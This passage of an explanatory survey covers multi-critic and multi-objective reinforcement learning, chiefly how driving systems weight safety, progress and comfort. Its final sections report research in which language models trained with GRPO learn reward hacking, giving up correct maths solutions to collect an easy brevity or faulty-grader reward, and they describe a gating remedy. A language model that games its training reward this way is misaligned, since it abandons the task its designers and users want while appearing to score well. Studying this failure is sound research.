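*Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) both modify TD3 to reduce the underestimation caused by taking the minimum. A simple alternative is to add a third critic and use the middle estimate, which is right on average if the critics' errors are independent and symmetric. In the ramp example, the middle estimates would average 1.0 for merging and 0.5 for waiting, so the car would usually merge. Choosing the action with the higher middle estimate would still cause some overestimation, though less than with one critic.

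Calibration limits the pessimism by using returns that drivers achieved. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Cal-QL, a modified version of CQL. For each recorded state, Cal-QL calculates the return b that the recorded driving earned from there, and it pushes an action's value down only while that value is above b. If a recorded merge earned 0.9 from this point, the conservative term stops lowering the merge's value once that value drops below 0.9.

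Their system, SOAR-Flow, replaces this abrupt stop with a gradual one. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each return and reduces the downward push as the mean falls. The push is at 84% of full strength when the mean is one standard deviation above b, 50% when the mean equals b, and 16% when it is one standard deviation below b.

In the MetaDrive driving simulator, SOAR-Flow completed every test drive safely with an average return of 352.3. Removing the calibration term reduced safe completion to 92% and the return to 338.0. Using the abrupt version of the term gave 98% and 348.0. On a real unmanned vehicle, the full system finished a figure-of-eight course in 15.4 seconds, compared with 16.7 for a fixed controller, and kept slightly more distance from the obstacles.

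These results show that careful calibration can coincide with faster driving, but they don't measure how much excessive pessimism hurts performance. Removing the calibration term also removes the conservative penalty, so the test compares calibrated caution with less caution. The baselines did not include ordinary CQL, and the system also used a safety filter during training.

*HyPlan* (2025) checks a driving critic's confidence after training, using a separate set of scenes. It runs the value network ten times per step with parts of it randomly switched off, records the average and spread of the predictions, and compares them with the actual errors. It then uses these errors to correct the estimates and the confidence in them. This could show that a spread of 0.8 on merges is much too wide, if the calibration scenes include enough merges.

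A car may also need to learn more about the drivers around it. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) notes that overly conservative methods sometimes fail to create a gap, and that planners can deadlock if they ignore how drivers respond to each other, which is known as the freezing robot problem. The paper describes a merging policy trained to account for how willing each driver is to slow down. If experience with such drivers reduced the critics' spread on merging from 0.8 to 0.3, the lowest of five estimates would average 0.65, and the car would merge even under the most cautious rule.

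## How are separate critics for safety, progress and comfort weighted?

With separate critics, engineers can see a bad trade-off that they would miss in a single total, but the policy still needs one number to learn from. A driving system therefore combines the critics' scores using weights, which determine how much extra progress makes up for a given loss of safety.

### Adding up before or after the critics learn

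Most driving systems add the objectives together before training a critic. In *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), for example, the critic learns from a weighted sum of terms for progress, safety, comfort, keeping to the path and obeying red lights.

The alternative keeps the terms apart until the critics have learned. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives a robot's critic one output per reward term and calculates a separate advantage from each. For a car with critics for safety, progress and comfort, the combined advantage would be

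A = w_s A_s + w_p A_p + w_c A_c

where each w is a weight. This is multi-critic weighting.

With fixed weights, the two designs are equivalent in principle. A return is a sum of discounted rewards, so the return from a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of the separate returns. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this for action values:

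Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Subtracting the policy's average value in each state gives the same relation for advantages. Both designs therefore give the policy the same update if the critics are exact, use the same discount factor and evaluate the same policy, and if the designers do not rescale the separate advantages.

In *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues used a simple driving simulator to compare a learner with one critic output per objective to a learner with a single total. The two did about equally well when a fixed weighted sum defined success. Their results differed when the formula was non-linear and penalized rough driving more harshly while the car was making progress. On a course with an obstacle, the single-total learner steadily drove away from both the obstacle and the destination, while the multi-objective learner improved consistently.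 The multi-objective learner also kept track of the rewards it had already collected, so separate outputs may not explain the whole difference.

Even with fixed weights, separate critics are useful for diagnosis. MacGlashan and colleagues measure each objective's influence by removing it from the total and checking how much the preferred action changes. A comfort critic that predicts a return of 50 for every action adds a lot to the total but does not affect which action is preferred. Separate critics also let designers change the weights without changing what any critic predicts. The existing critics can evaluate the current policy under the new weights immediately, although they must keep training as the policy changes.

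Separate critics bring these benefits but are harder to train. On eight simulated control tasks, a simple version of SAC with separate value estimates did significantly worse than ordinary SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues traced part of the problem to taking the lower of two estimates for each objective separately. Suppose one network predicts −2 for safety and +3 for progress, and a second predicts −1 and +1. With weights of 1, their totals are +1 and 0, but taking the lower value for each objective gives −2 + 1 = −1, lower than either total. They instead used all the predictions from the network with the lower total. With this change and a method for handling conflicts between the critics' training gradients, the separate version slightly outperformed ordinary SAC.

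Another mistake is to calculate each critic's estimate as if the car will next take the best action for that critic's objective alone. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises an earlier design for this. Suppose that after a merge, braking would earn 1 for safety and 0 for progress, while accelerating would earn 0 for safety and 1 for progress. If both weights are 0.5, either action is worth 0.5. But if the safety estimate is based on braking and the progress estimate on accelerating, the combined estimate is 1.0, which the car can't achieve.

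### When the weights reverse the decision

Suppose a merge into a tight gap has an advantage of −2 for safety, +1 for progress and +0.2 for comfort. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined advantage is

0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88,

so training makes the merge less likely. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it is

0.1 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = +0.62,

and training makes the same merge more likely, even though none of the critics has changed its estimate.

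If comfort keeps a weight of 0.1 and the weights sum to 1, a safety weight of w_s leaves 0.9 − w_s for progress. The combined advantage is then 0.92 − 3w_s, which becomes negative when w_s exceeds about 0.31. A minimum safety weight of 0.35 would therefore block this merge, because the combined advantage would be −0.13 or lower.

A fixed floor can prevent bad weights from hiding the safety critic's warning, but only if the critic recognises the danger. If it misjudges a lorry's speed and gives the merge −0.5 instead of −2, the combined advantage becomes negative only when the safety weight exceeds about 0.61. At the floor of 0.35, the combined advantage would be about +0.40.

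### Weights depend on the scale of each objective

A weight set by hand reflects both how important an objective is and the units it is measured in. Ajridi and colleagues, in one of their linear formulas, gave distance a weight of 0.5, reaching the destination 1, g-force 0.03 and jerk 0.000033. Jerk can have much larger numerical values than distance, so its small weight does not necessarily mean that smoothness is 15,000 times less important.

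Designers can put the objectives on a common scale by dividing each advantage by its standard deviation across a batch of experience, but this can change the decision. If the standard deviations are 4 for safety, 0.5 for progress and 0.2 for comfort, the merge's advantages become −0.5, +2 and +1. With the same weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted sum changes from −0.88 to +0.40. A designer who adds normalisation therefore needs to choose the weights again.

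Normalisation helps when one objective would otherwise dominate the others. *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) warns that a policy trained on summed rewards may neglect difficult motions in favour of easy ones. It trains a separate critic for each objective and gives each a fixed weight in the policy update. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses three critics for a legged robot with an arm, and adds their normalised advantages. Rewards for the timing of foot contacts come less often than the others, so they have their own critic.

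The same issue arises in GRPO, which has no critic and compares several attempts at the same task. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them up, then normalises the total so that it does not grow with the number of rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies GDPO to programs that represent music, explains that rewards with high variance can dominate if they are added before being normalised.

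Consider four simulated merges that each score 0 or 1 for safety and for progress:

| Merge | Safety | Progress | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and slow | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Unsafe and fast | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Safe and fast | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Safe and slow | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

The last column shows the advantages before the final normalisation. If the rewards are summed first, the unsafe merge gets the same advantage as the slow ones. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that summing loses information in general, because all combinations of rewards with the same total get the same advantage.

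Normalising first penalises the unsafe merge more, but only because it is the exception in this group. If three of the four merges were unsafe and only one was slow, slowness would get the larger penalty. Normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. If all the merges are almost equally comfortable, dividing by the tiny standard deviation in comfort makes a barely noticeable jolt count as much as a typical difference in safety.

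### Learning the weights from drivers or from a safety budget

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from human behaviour. Suppose drivers refuse a merge with advantages of −2 for safety, +1 for progress and +0.2 for comfort, but accept another where the safety advantage is −1 and the others are the same. If the weights sum to 1 and comfort's weight is 0.1, the refusal implies a safety weight above 0.31 and the acceptance implies one below 0.46. More examples could narrow this range, although careless drivers would lower the estimated safety weight.

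A Lagrange multiplier instead adjusts the weight on safety until the policy stays within a limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two critics, one for reward and one for safety cost. If J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the permitted cost, the policy maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

while the multiplier λ changes after each round to

max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)),

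where α is a step size. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) calls this the most common approach to reinforcement learning with constraints.

In the ramp example, suppose the merge has a reward advantage of 1.2 and a cost advantage of 2, meaning that it costs two units more than the policy's average action. Its combined advantage is 1.2 − 2λ, which is positive when λ is 0.2, so training favours the merge. If the policy's average cost stays at 3, the limit is 1 and α is 0.05, λ rises by 0.1 per round. After five rounds λ is 0.7, the combined advantage is negative, and training starts to discourage the merge.

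*SafeDojo* (2026), a robotics paper, uses a multiplier instead of a fixed penalty because a policy can incur a fixed penalty whenever the reward is high enough to outweigh it. It normalises reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses the same basic arrangement for highway driving, with a reward critic, a safety-cost critic and a multiplier that enforces a safety budget.

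The budget usually limits the average cost of a whole drive. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee safety in every state. A car could take large risks on ramps and still stay within its budget by driving very carefully on open road. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant in which the multiplier depends on the state, so safety can have more weight on a ramp than on open road.

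A multiplier also depends on an accurate measure of cost. If the cost counts crashes but not near misses, a policy with many near misses can appear well within its budget. The multiplier then falls, possibly to zero, and safety has less influence when it should have more. A minimum value for λ would prevent this, but it would also make the policy somewhat more cautious when the measured cost is right.

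### Changing the weights with the situation

Designers can also give the weights to the policy as an input. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) extends PPO in this way. The policy and critic both receive the weights, and the critic predicts a separate return for each objective. Training covers many sets of weights, so an operator can later change the trade-off without training another policy.

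A car could then give more weight to comfort on an empty road and to safety on a ramp. A language model could set the weights based on a description of the scene. But flexible weights make a safety floor more important. If a system raised the weight on progress to 0.8 whenever the car was late, it would encourage the tight merge in the earlier example.

### Putting safety first without stopping the car

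A designer can also rank the objectives instead of weighing safety against progress. If safety has strict priority, no amount of progress could make up for the merge's safety advantage of −2. But tiny differences in safety also become decisive. If waiting scores 0.001 higher on safety than merging, the car waits, however much time it loses. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict priority can therefore leave a car stationary, especially because value estimates are noisy.

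One method gives each objective its own output, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. For each objective, it builds an ideal result from the best return that any action offers at each point in the range, then measures how far each action falls short of it. If two actions' shortfalls differ by less than a set tolerance, the next objective in the ranking decides between them. Designers can also leave two objectives, such as comfort and efficiency, unranked.

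For a simplified example, suppose waiting has a safety return of 0.8 in a good outcome and 0.6 in a bad one, and merging has 1.0 and −1.0. The ideal is 1.0 and 0.6. Waiting falls short by 0.1 on average and merging by 0.8, so waiting wins on safety at a tolerance of 0.5. If merging's bad outcome were 0.5 instead, it would fall short by only 0.05. The two actions would tie on safety, and progress would decide. (The actual method normalises the returns first.)

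Abouelazm and colleagues report that their method had a higher success rate in CARLA, with fewer collisions and departures from the road, than a standard method that predicts a range of returns or an ensemble version of it. The tolerances still need tuning, because if a tolerance is too large, a real danger counts as a tie.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* applies priorities to the policy's updates instead. If the update for a lower-priority objective conflicts with the update for a higher-priority one, the method removes the conflicting part and keeps the rest. For a car, it could remove the part of a progress update that encourages tight merges and keep the part that encourages faster driving on open road.

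### Twelve critics on a highway

*Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate ensemble of critics for each objective, with six for safety and six for general performance. The safety reward subtracts 10 for a collision or for leaving the road, and adds up to 0.5 for a longer time to collision with the vehicle ahead. The general reward covers speed, smooth control and how much other vehicles have to change speed.

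The system averages each group of six critics and combines the averages with fixed weights:

Q = 0.4 × Q_safety + 0.6 × Q_general

The policy chooses whether to change lanes, how long the path into the new lane should be, and how hard to accelerate or brake.

Disagreement among the critics guides exploration during training. The system calculates the variance within each group and combines the two using the same 0.4 and 0.6 weights. When the result is high, the car is more likely to try the lane choice that the critics disagree about most. It also adjusts its path and acceleration towards more uncertain values. This exploration fades as training continues.

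UWO would instead lower the value of uncertain actions. Seeking out those actions in a simulator gives the car experience that an overly cautious policy misses, but this design doesn't make the trained car more cautious when its critics disagree.

Jin and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated three-lane highway with moderately heavy traffic, using six random seeds. They tested it for 200 episodes in the same simulation, then on HighD, a dataset of recorded highway traffic in which the other vehicles follow their original paths whatever the policy's car does. The four baselines used a single reward with the same 0.4 and 0.6 weights. They also tested their own system with parts removed.

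| System | Speed, simulated (m/s) | Collision rate | Speed, HighD (m/s) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.87 | 0.04% | 15.27 | 0.01% |
| One critic per objective, no uncertainty-guided exploration | 10.63 | 0.03% | 14.71 | 0.01% |
| One critic in total, no uncertainty-guided exploration | 10.36 | 0.08% | 13.49 | 0.04% |
| One critic per objective, lane choices only | 9.22 | 0.06% | 14.68 | 0.04% |
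| SAC, lane choice and acceleration | 9.62 | 0.12% | 13.58 | 0.05% |
| PPO, lane choice and acceleration | 9.57 | 0.13% | 13.32 | 0.04% |
| SAC, direct steering and acceleration | 6.95 | 0.01% | 10.12 | 0.00% |
| DQN, lane choices only | 8.18 | 0.38% | 12.74 | 0.29% |

DQN is an older method that chooses among a fixed set of actions. The full system was the fastest in both tests. Among the four baselines, only SAC with direct steering had fewer collisions than the full system, and it drove much more slowly, mostly following other cars.

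The second and third rows give the best evidence for separate critics, because they differ mainly in whether safety has its own critic. The car with a separate safety critic had fewer collisions and drove faster in both tests, although the car with one critic steered more smoothly in the simulated traffic. Adding six-critic ensembles and guided exploration made the car somewhat faster but did not reduce collisions further. The clearest benefit of these additions was faster training, which levelled off after about 1,400 episodes instead of 1,700.

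The collision rates are hard to interpret. If they were percentages of the 200 episodes, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 0.5%, so Jin and colleagues must have calculated them some other way, perhaps per time step. They do not explain how, and the differences could come from only a few crashes.

With fixed weights and exact critics, separating safety should have made no difference, so any real benefit must come from how the networks learn. Safety alone may be easier to predict than a mixed total. The critics also aren't trained quite as this equivalence assumes, because most of each critic's loss assumes that the car's next lane choice will be the best one for that critic's own objective. A smaller part of the loss uses the weighted total, which partly corrects this. The tests covered only highways, so they don't show how the system would handle a ramp.

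### One reward for finishing the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, take the opposite approach and try to remove the trade-offs from the reward. At each step, the car earns

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that it has just completed. Each factor p is 1 in normal driving and falls towards 0 for a minor infraction, such as speeding, uncomfortable movement or driving away from the lane centre. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the episode, so the car earns nothing more. T is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light.

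Suppose the car completes 0.2% of the route while driving 4 km/h too fast and risking a collision within the next second. The speeding and the collision risk each multiply its reward by 0.5, so it receives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A parked car receives no reward because it makes no progress, whereas under a weighted sum it could continue to receive reward for safety and comfort.

Jaeger and colleagues found a similar problem with the reward from Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. Hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and direction, and the reward adds terms for matching each one. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns reward. Some policies learned to wait through the short green light and earn more reward when it turned red again. Separate critics might have made this easier to notice, but with the same fixed weights they would have rewarded it just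 as much.

The simpler reward gives a learner less guidance, and at first it worked worse. Jaeger and colleagues trained PPO with two sizes of mini-batch (the group of recorded steps used for each update). The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
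| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With larger mini-batches, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car scored well for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches reduce the randomness that might otherwise help a policy get unstuck.

Larger mini-batches make it practical to use many simulators at once. Trained on 300 million recorded steps, CaRL reached a driving score of 64 on 36 CARLA routes. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and the best planner that imitates other drivers scored 62. A rule-based planner scored 73, helped by information about upcoming scenarios that the other planners did not have. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach reflects far more training as well as a different reward. The table's comparison, in which the two rewards' best results are 38 and 34, is a fairer test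 of the reward alone.

On nuPlan, a simulator based on real driving, CaRL also scored 91.3 out of 100 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. These were the best results among the purely learned planners in the main comparison, but slightly below a rule-based one. Because nuPlan scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes early, the reward needed a bonus for every step. Without it, the policy drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The bonus made up 60% of the reward available in a scene, so the design still relied partly on weighting. The penalty factors also set trade-offs. With a factor of 0.5 for a near collision, the car can still gain reward overall if the risky move gains enough progress.

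Jaeger and colleagues improved their nuPlan results by adding scores for time to collision, speed and comfort to route completion, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. With twice as much training, this version scored 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of the rule-based planner in both kinds of traffic. In early CARLA experiments, this reward made driving worse because a stationary car received full marks for all three added terms. nuPlan scenes start with the car already moving at a human driver's speed, which makes it much easier for the policy to avoid learning to stay still.

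## Can combining sound rewards create a new way to cheat?

In an early CARLA experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, a comfort term made driving worse. The term measured comfort correctly, since a stationary car does give a smooth ride. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a similar failure in language models, where a policy gives up a hard task to collect an easier reward that the designers had added as an extra. In their definition, multi-reward hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the combined reward earns less true reward than some other policy would. The fault can therefore lie in the combination even if each reward is sound.

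### A hard reward and an easy one

Li and colleagues start with a simple model that has two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The primary reward is hard to earn and is for what the designers mainly want, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. The auxiliary reward is easy to earn and is for a desirable extra, such as a short answer. The policy can write a short guess, a worked solution or a useless answer that earns nothing.

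Two numbers describe the task. The compatibility η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards at once. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that a worked solution is still correct when it does not earn both. A guess always earns the auxiliary reward. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Short guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 |
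| Auxiliary reward only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary reward only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

If the designers add the two rewards, a guess earns 1.10 on average and a worked solution earns 1.01. But suppose they care about correctness nine times as much as brevity, so the true reward is 0.9 times the primary reward plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. Then the guess is worth 0.19 and the worked solution 0.83. The sum wrongly ranks the guess higher because a worked solution earns nothing 9% of the time, while a guess always earns something.

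If the designers truly valued the two rewards equally, guessing would be the right choice. Otherwise, the sum can fairly be described as a case of ordinary reward hacking with badly chosen weights, but inspecting each reward separately would not reveal the problem.

### Why GRPO ends up guessing

Guessing is the best policy for the sum of the two rewards. Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that GRPO's average update leads to guessing from any starting policy, even one that nearly always works the problem out. The proof covers any rule for combining the rewards that treats them alike, gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two than for one. It also requires η and ρ to be below 1.

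The proof compares a guess with a worked solution in the same group of answers. In the 10% of cases where either answer would earn both rewards, they tie. In the other cases, the guess always earns one reward, while the worked solution earns one 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. So the guess's reward is never lower and sometimes higher. If the rest of the group stays the same, a higher reward never lowers an answer's advantage and usually raises it. A guess therefore has a higher expected advantage than a worked solution, whatever the policy currently does.

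This doesn't settle the outcome yet, because training affects common actions more than rare ones. Each action has an adjustable number that determines its probability, and the expected change in that number is

α × p × m

where α is the step size, p is the action's current probability and m is its expected advantage. While many answers are still useless, common worked solutions can gain faster than rare guesses. But the advantages, weighted by these probabilities, always average zero. Once the useless answers have almost disappeared, guesses and worked solutions can't both be above average. The guess has the higher advantage, so its advantage is positive and the worked solution's is negative, and guessing takes over.

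Li and colleagues calculated this for groups of eight, starting from 50% useless answers, 5% guesses and 45% worked solutions. At first, worked solutions became more common and the true reward rose. Then both fell, and guesses reached 99% of answers after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the takeover lasts. When nearly all answers are worked solutions, the pull towards guessing is proportional to (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so it is weak if the two rewards often go together or worked solutions rarely fail. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one starting policy needed a million updates, and a real training run could easily stop before then.

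### Every ordinary combination failed somewhere

To test the prediction, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The models earned the primary reward for a correct final answer. In one test, they earned an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, they earned it for a negative final answer. This imitates a fault in an automatic grader, because only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of unseen problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

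| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
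| Each standardised separately | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When the reward was the average of correctness and brevity, the 4B model's answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough for a formatted guess. Its score still rose from 0.076 to 0.220, but its original answers averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512, so the limit probably cut many of them off. The score of 0.634 from training on correctness alone is a fairer comparison.

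Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives credit only when an answer earns both. This is not WCO, because the two rewards measure different things. The theorem does not cover the minimum, because a short answer earns nothing unless it is also correct. However, a long, correct solution also earns nothing. In the simple model, guesses and worked solutions both average 0.1 under this rule, so the policy has no reason to work the problem out. In the negative-answer test, about 95% of the problems offered no reward.

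The Lagrangian rule required at least half of the answers to earn the auxiliary reward and adjusted a multiplier on that reward. Once the policy met the target, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The models still did not recover, presumably because a policy that almost always guesses rarely writes a worked solution for training to reinforce. Nobody tested the more natural constraint, a minimum rate of correct answers, so this result is weaker evidence against constraints than it seems.

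*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) introduced standardising each reward separately to handle rewards with different spreads. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage from their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the wider one and 0.20 with the narrower one. Separate standardisation makes both correlations 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model earned high readability scores by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it used no Japanese characters. A language model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for translations from the model trained with separate standardisation.

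Separate standardisation probably failed in the maths tests because both rewards already ran from 0 to 1, and the problem was instead that one was much easier to earn.

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not make the average work either. With β = 0.01 the models still collapsed in all four tests, and with β = 1 they hardly improved on their starting accuracy.

The same thing happened when the models wrote programs. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.593 when Li and colleagues rewarded only correctness, and 0.350 when they averaged that reward with one for running in under 60 milliseconds. It was 0.108 with a limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The brevity and 60-millisecond rewards are better evidence that sound rewards can combine badly, because the other two auxiliary rewards were faulty by design.

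A collapse can also come late. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the average of correctness and negative answers kept up with one trained on correctness alone for most of the run. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model, so a check halfway through would have missed the problem.

### How a small weight disappears

Weighting the rewards 0.9 and 0.1, which seems the obvious fix, worked on the 4B model but not on the 1.7B model in the negative-answer test, and it failed on both in the brevity test. The problem arises because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

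Suppose that all eight answers in a group are wrong and two of them earn the auxiliary reward. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is 0.043, so each of the two answers has an advantage of

(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.043 ≈ 1.73.

On a problem that the model can't yet solve, the weight doesn't affect the advantage. The advantage is 1.73 with a weight of either 0.9 or 0.001, because the mean and the standard deviation scale with the weight.

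If two of the other six answers are correct and earn 0.9 each, the standard deviation rises to 0.38, and the wrong answers with the auxiliary reward have an advantage of −0.40. A small weight therefore helps only when the group contains a correct answer. At the start, only about 7% of the 1.7B model's answers and 5% of the 4B model's were correct, so most groups of eight would have had none. The 4B model may have avoided the problem in the negative-answer test because it learned more quickly to solve problems, but the experiment does not isolate the reason.

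Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model in the negative-answer test. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers. In the simple model with η = 0 and ρ = 0.3, a policy that initially favours the auxiliary behaviour keeps it even if the auxiliary weight is a thousandth of the primary one.

The simple model predicts that, without division by the standard deviation, worked solutions win whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested that version of GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed. It might do better with unequal weights.

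Weights also had little effect in an independent experiment in *GDPO*, although the models did not collapse. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The models learned to meet the 4,000-token length limit within about 100 steps. Their accuracy dipped during those steps but later recovered, probably because many worked solutions fit within the limit.

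### Paying for the extra only after the main task succeeds

Trust-anchored gating (TAG), the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, gives auxiliary credit only to answers that also earn the primary reward:

reward = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. A wrong guess therefore earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. In the simple model, GRPO's average update now leads to worked solutions from any starting policy, provided λ and ρ are above 0 and η is below 1. From the starting policy described earlier, worked solutions reached 99% after 395 updates.

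TAG kept most of the benefit of both rewards in the Qwen brevity tests. The 4B model's answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone, while pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. The choice of λ mattered little, since the 1.7B model's accuracy was 25–28% for all values from 0.25 to 4. *GDPO* had earlier used the same kind of gate, giving the length reward only for correct answers. This raised a 7B model's accuracy on the competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

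Brevity reduced accuracy more on two Llama models, from 76.6% with correctness alone to 65.7% and 62.7% with TAG. The Lagrangian rule also kept accuracy above 60% on these models, so TAG's clear lead in the Qwen tests may not hold for every model.

To use TAG, designers also have to specify which reward is primary. They will often know this, but if they don't, Li and colleagues suggest training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. The reward whose copy changed least from the original becomes the anchor and replaces R_P in the formula. They reason that an easily exploited reward tends to create a strange habit that the original model almost never showed, which moves its copy further from the original.

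They measure the movement with the reverse KL divergence, which averages log(new probability ÷ old probability) over text written by the trained copy. The forward version averages log(old probability ÷ new probability) over text written by the original model, where the new habit almost never appears. Suppose 5% of the copy's answers follow a habit that had a one-in-a-million chance in the original. The forward divergence is about 0.05 and the reverse is about 0.49. If the habit originally had a one-in-a-trillion chance, the forward divergence is still about 0.05, but the reverse rises to about 1.18.

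In the 4B brevity test, the reverse divergence per token was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, so the method rightly chose correctness, which had the lower value, as the anchor. Forward divergence would have led to the wrong choice, because it was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness. With reverse divergence, the method chose correctness in every setting tested.

However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that barely changes the policy isn't necessarily sound. In their simple model, a copy that has learned to always take one action has a reverse divergence of −log p, where p is that action's original probability. The method therefore favours actions the original policy already took often, whether or not they were good. The proofs also cover only two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Since all the auxiliary rewards in the experiments were synthetic, we don't know how often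 those designers use in practice would cause a collapse.

### Harm among correct answers

A gate stops wrong answers from earning the extra reward, but that reward can still have too much influence among correct answers. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained models on maths, code, instruction following and writing, with gated length rewards and separate standardisation. Writing also had a gated score from a reward model. Dropping all the gated rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter model's maths score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3.

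The maths problem arises when all eight answers in a group are correct. The length reward alone then ranks them, and standardisation magnifies even trivial differences, as it could with comfort. An answer that scores 0.01 less for length than the other seven gets −2.47. In a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones that earn full length credit, each wrong answer gets only −1.87.

Leng and colleagues adjust the standardised auxiliary scores as little as possible to meet two conditions. An answer with a higher primary reward must never have a lower auxiliary score, and all answers with the full primary reward must have the same auxiliary score. The adjustment raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over 15 benchmarks from 54.3 to 58.7, a better result than dropping the gated rewards gave. However, training no longer favours the shorter of two correct maths answers, a preference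 TAG needs to shorten solutions. Designers may therefore have to choose between brevity and some accuracy.

### A comfortable car that never merges

A comfort reward that a car can earn by standing still on the motorway ramp could have the same effect as the brevity reward in Li and colleagues' work, with a completed merge corresponding to a correct answer. A parked car would earn the comfort reward every time, whereas an attempted merge sometimes fails. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues did not test driving. The cars that learned to wait at green lights in Jaeger's experiments fit the pattern, but they were exploiting a reward for matching a target speed. In many of those training runs, the cars eventually stopped waiting at green lights, although they still slowed down as they approached them.

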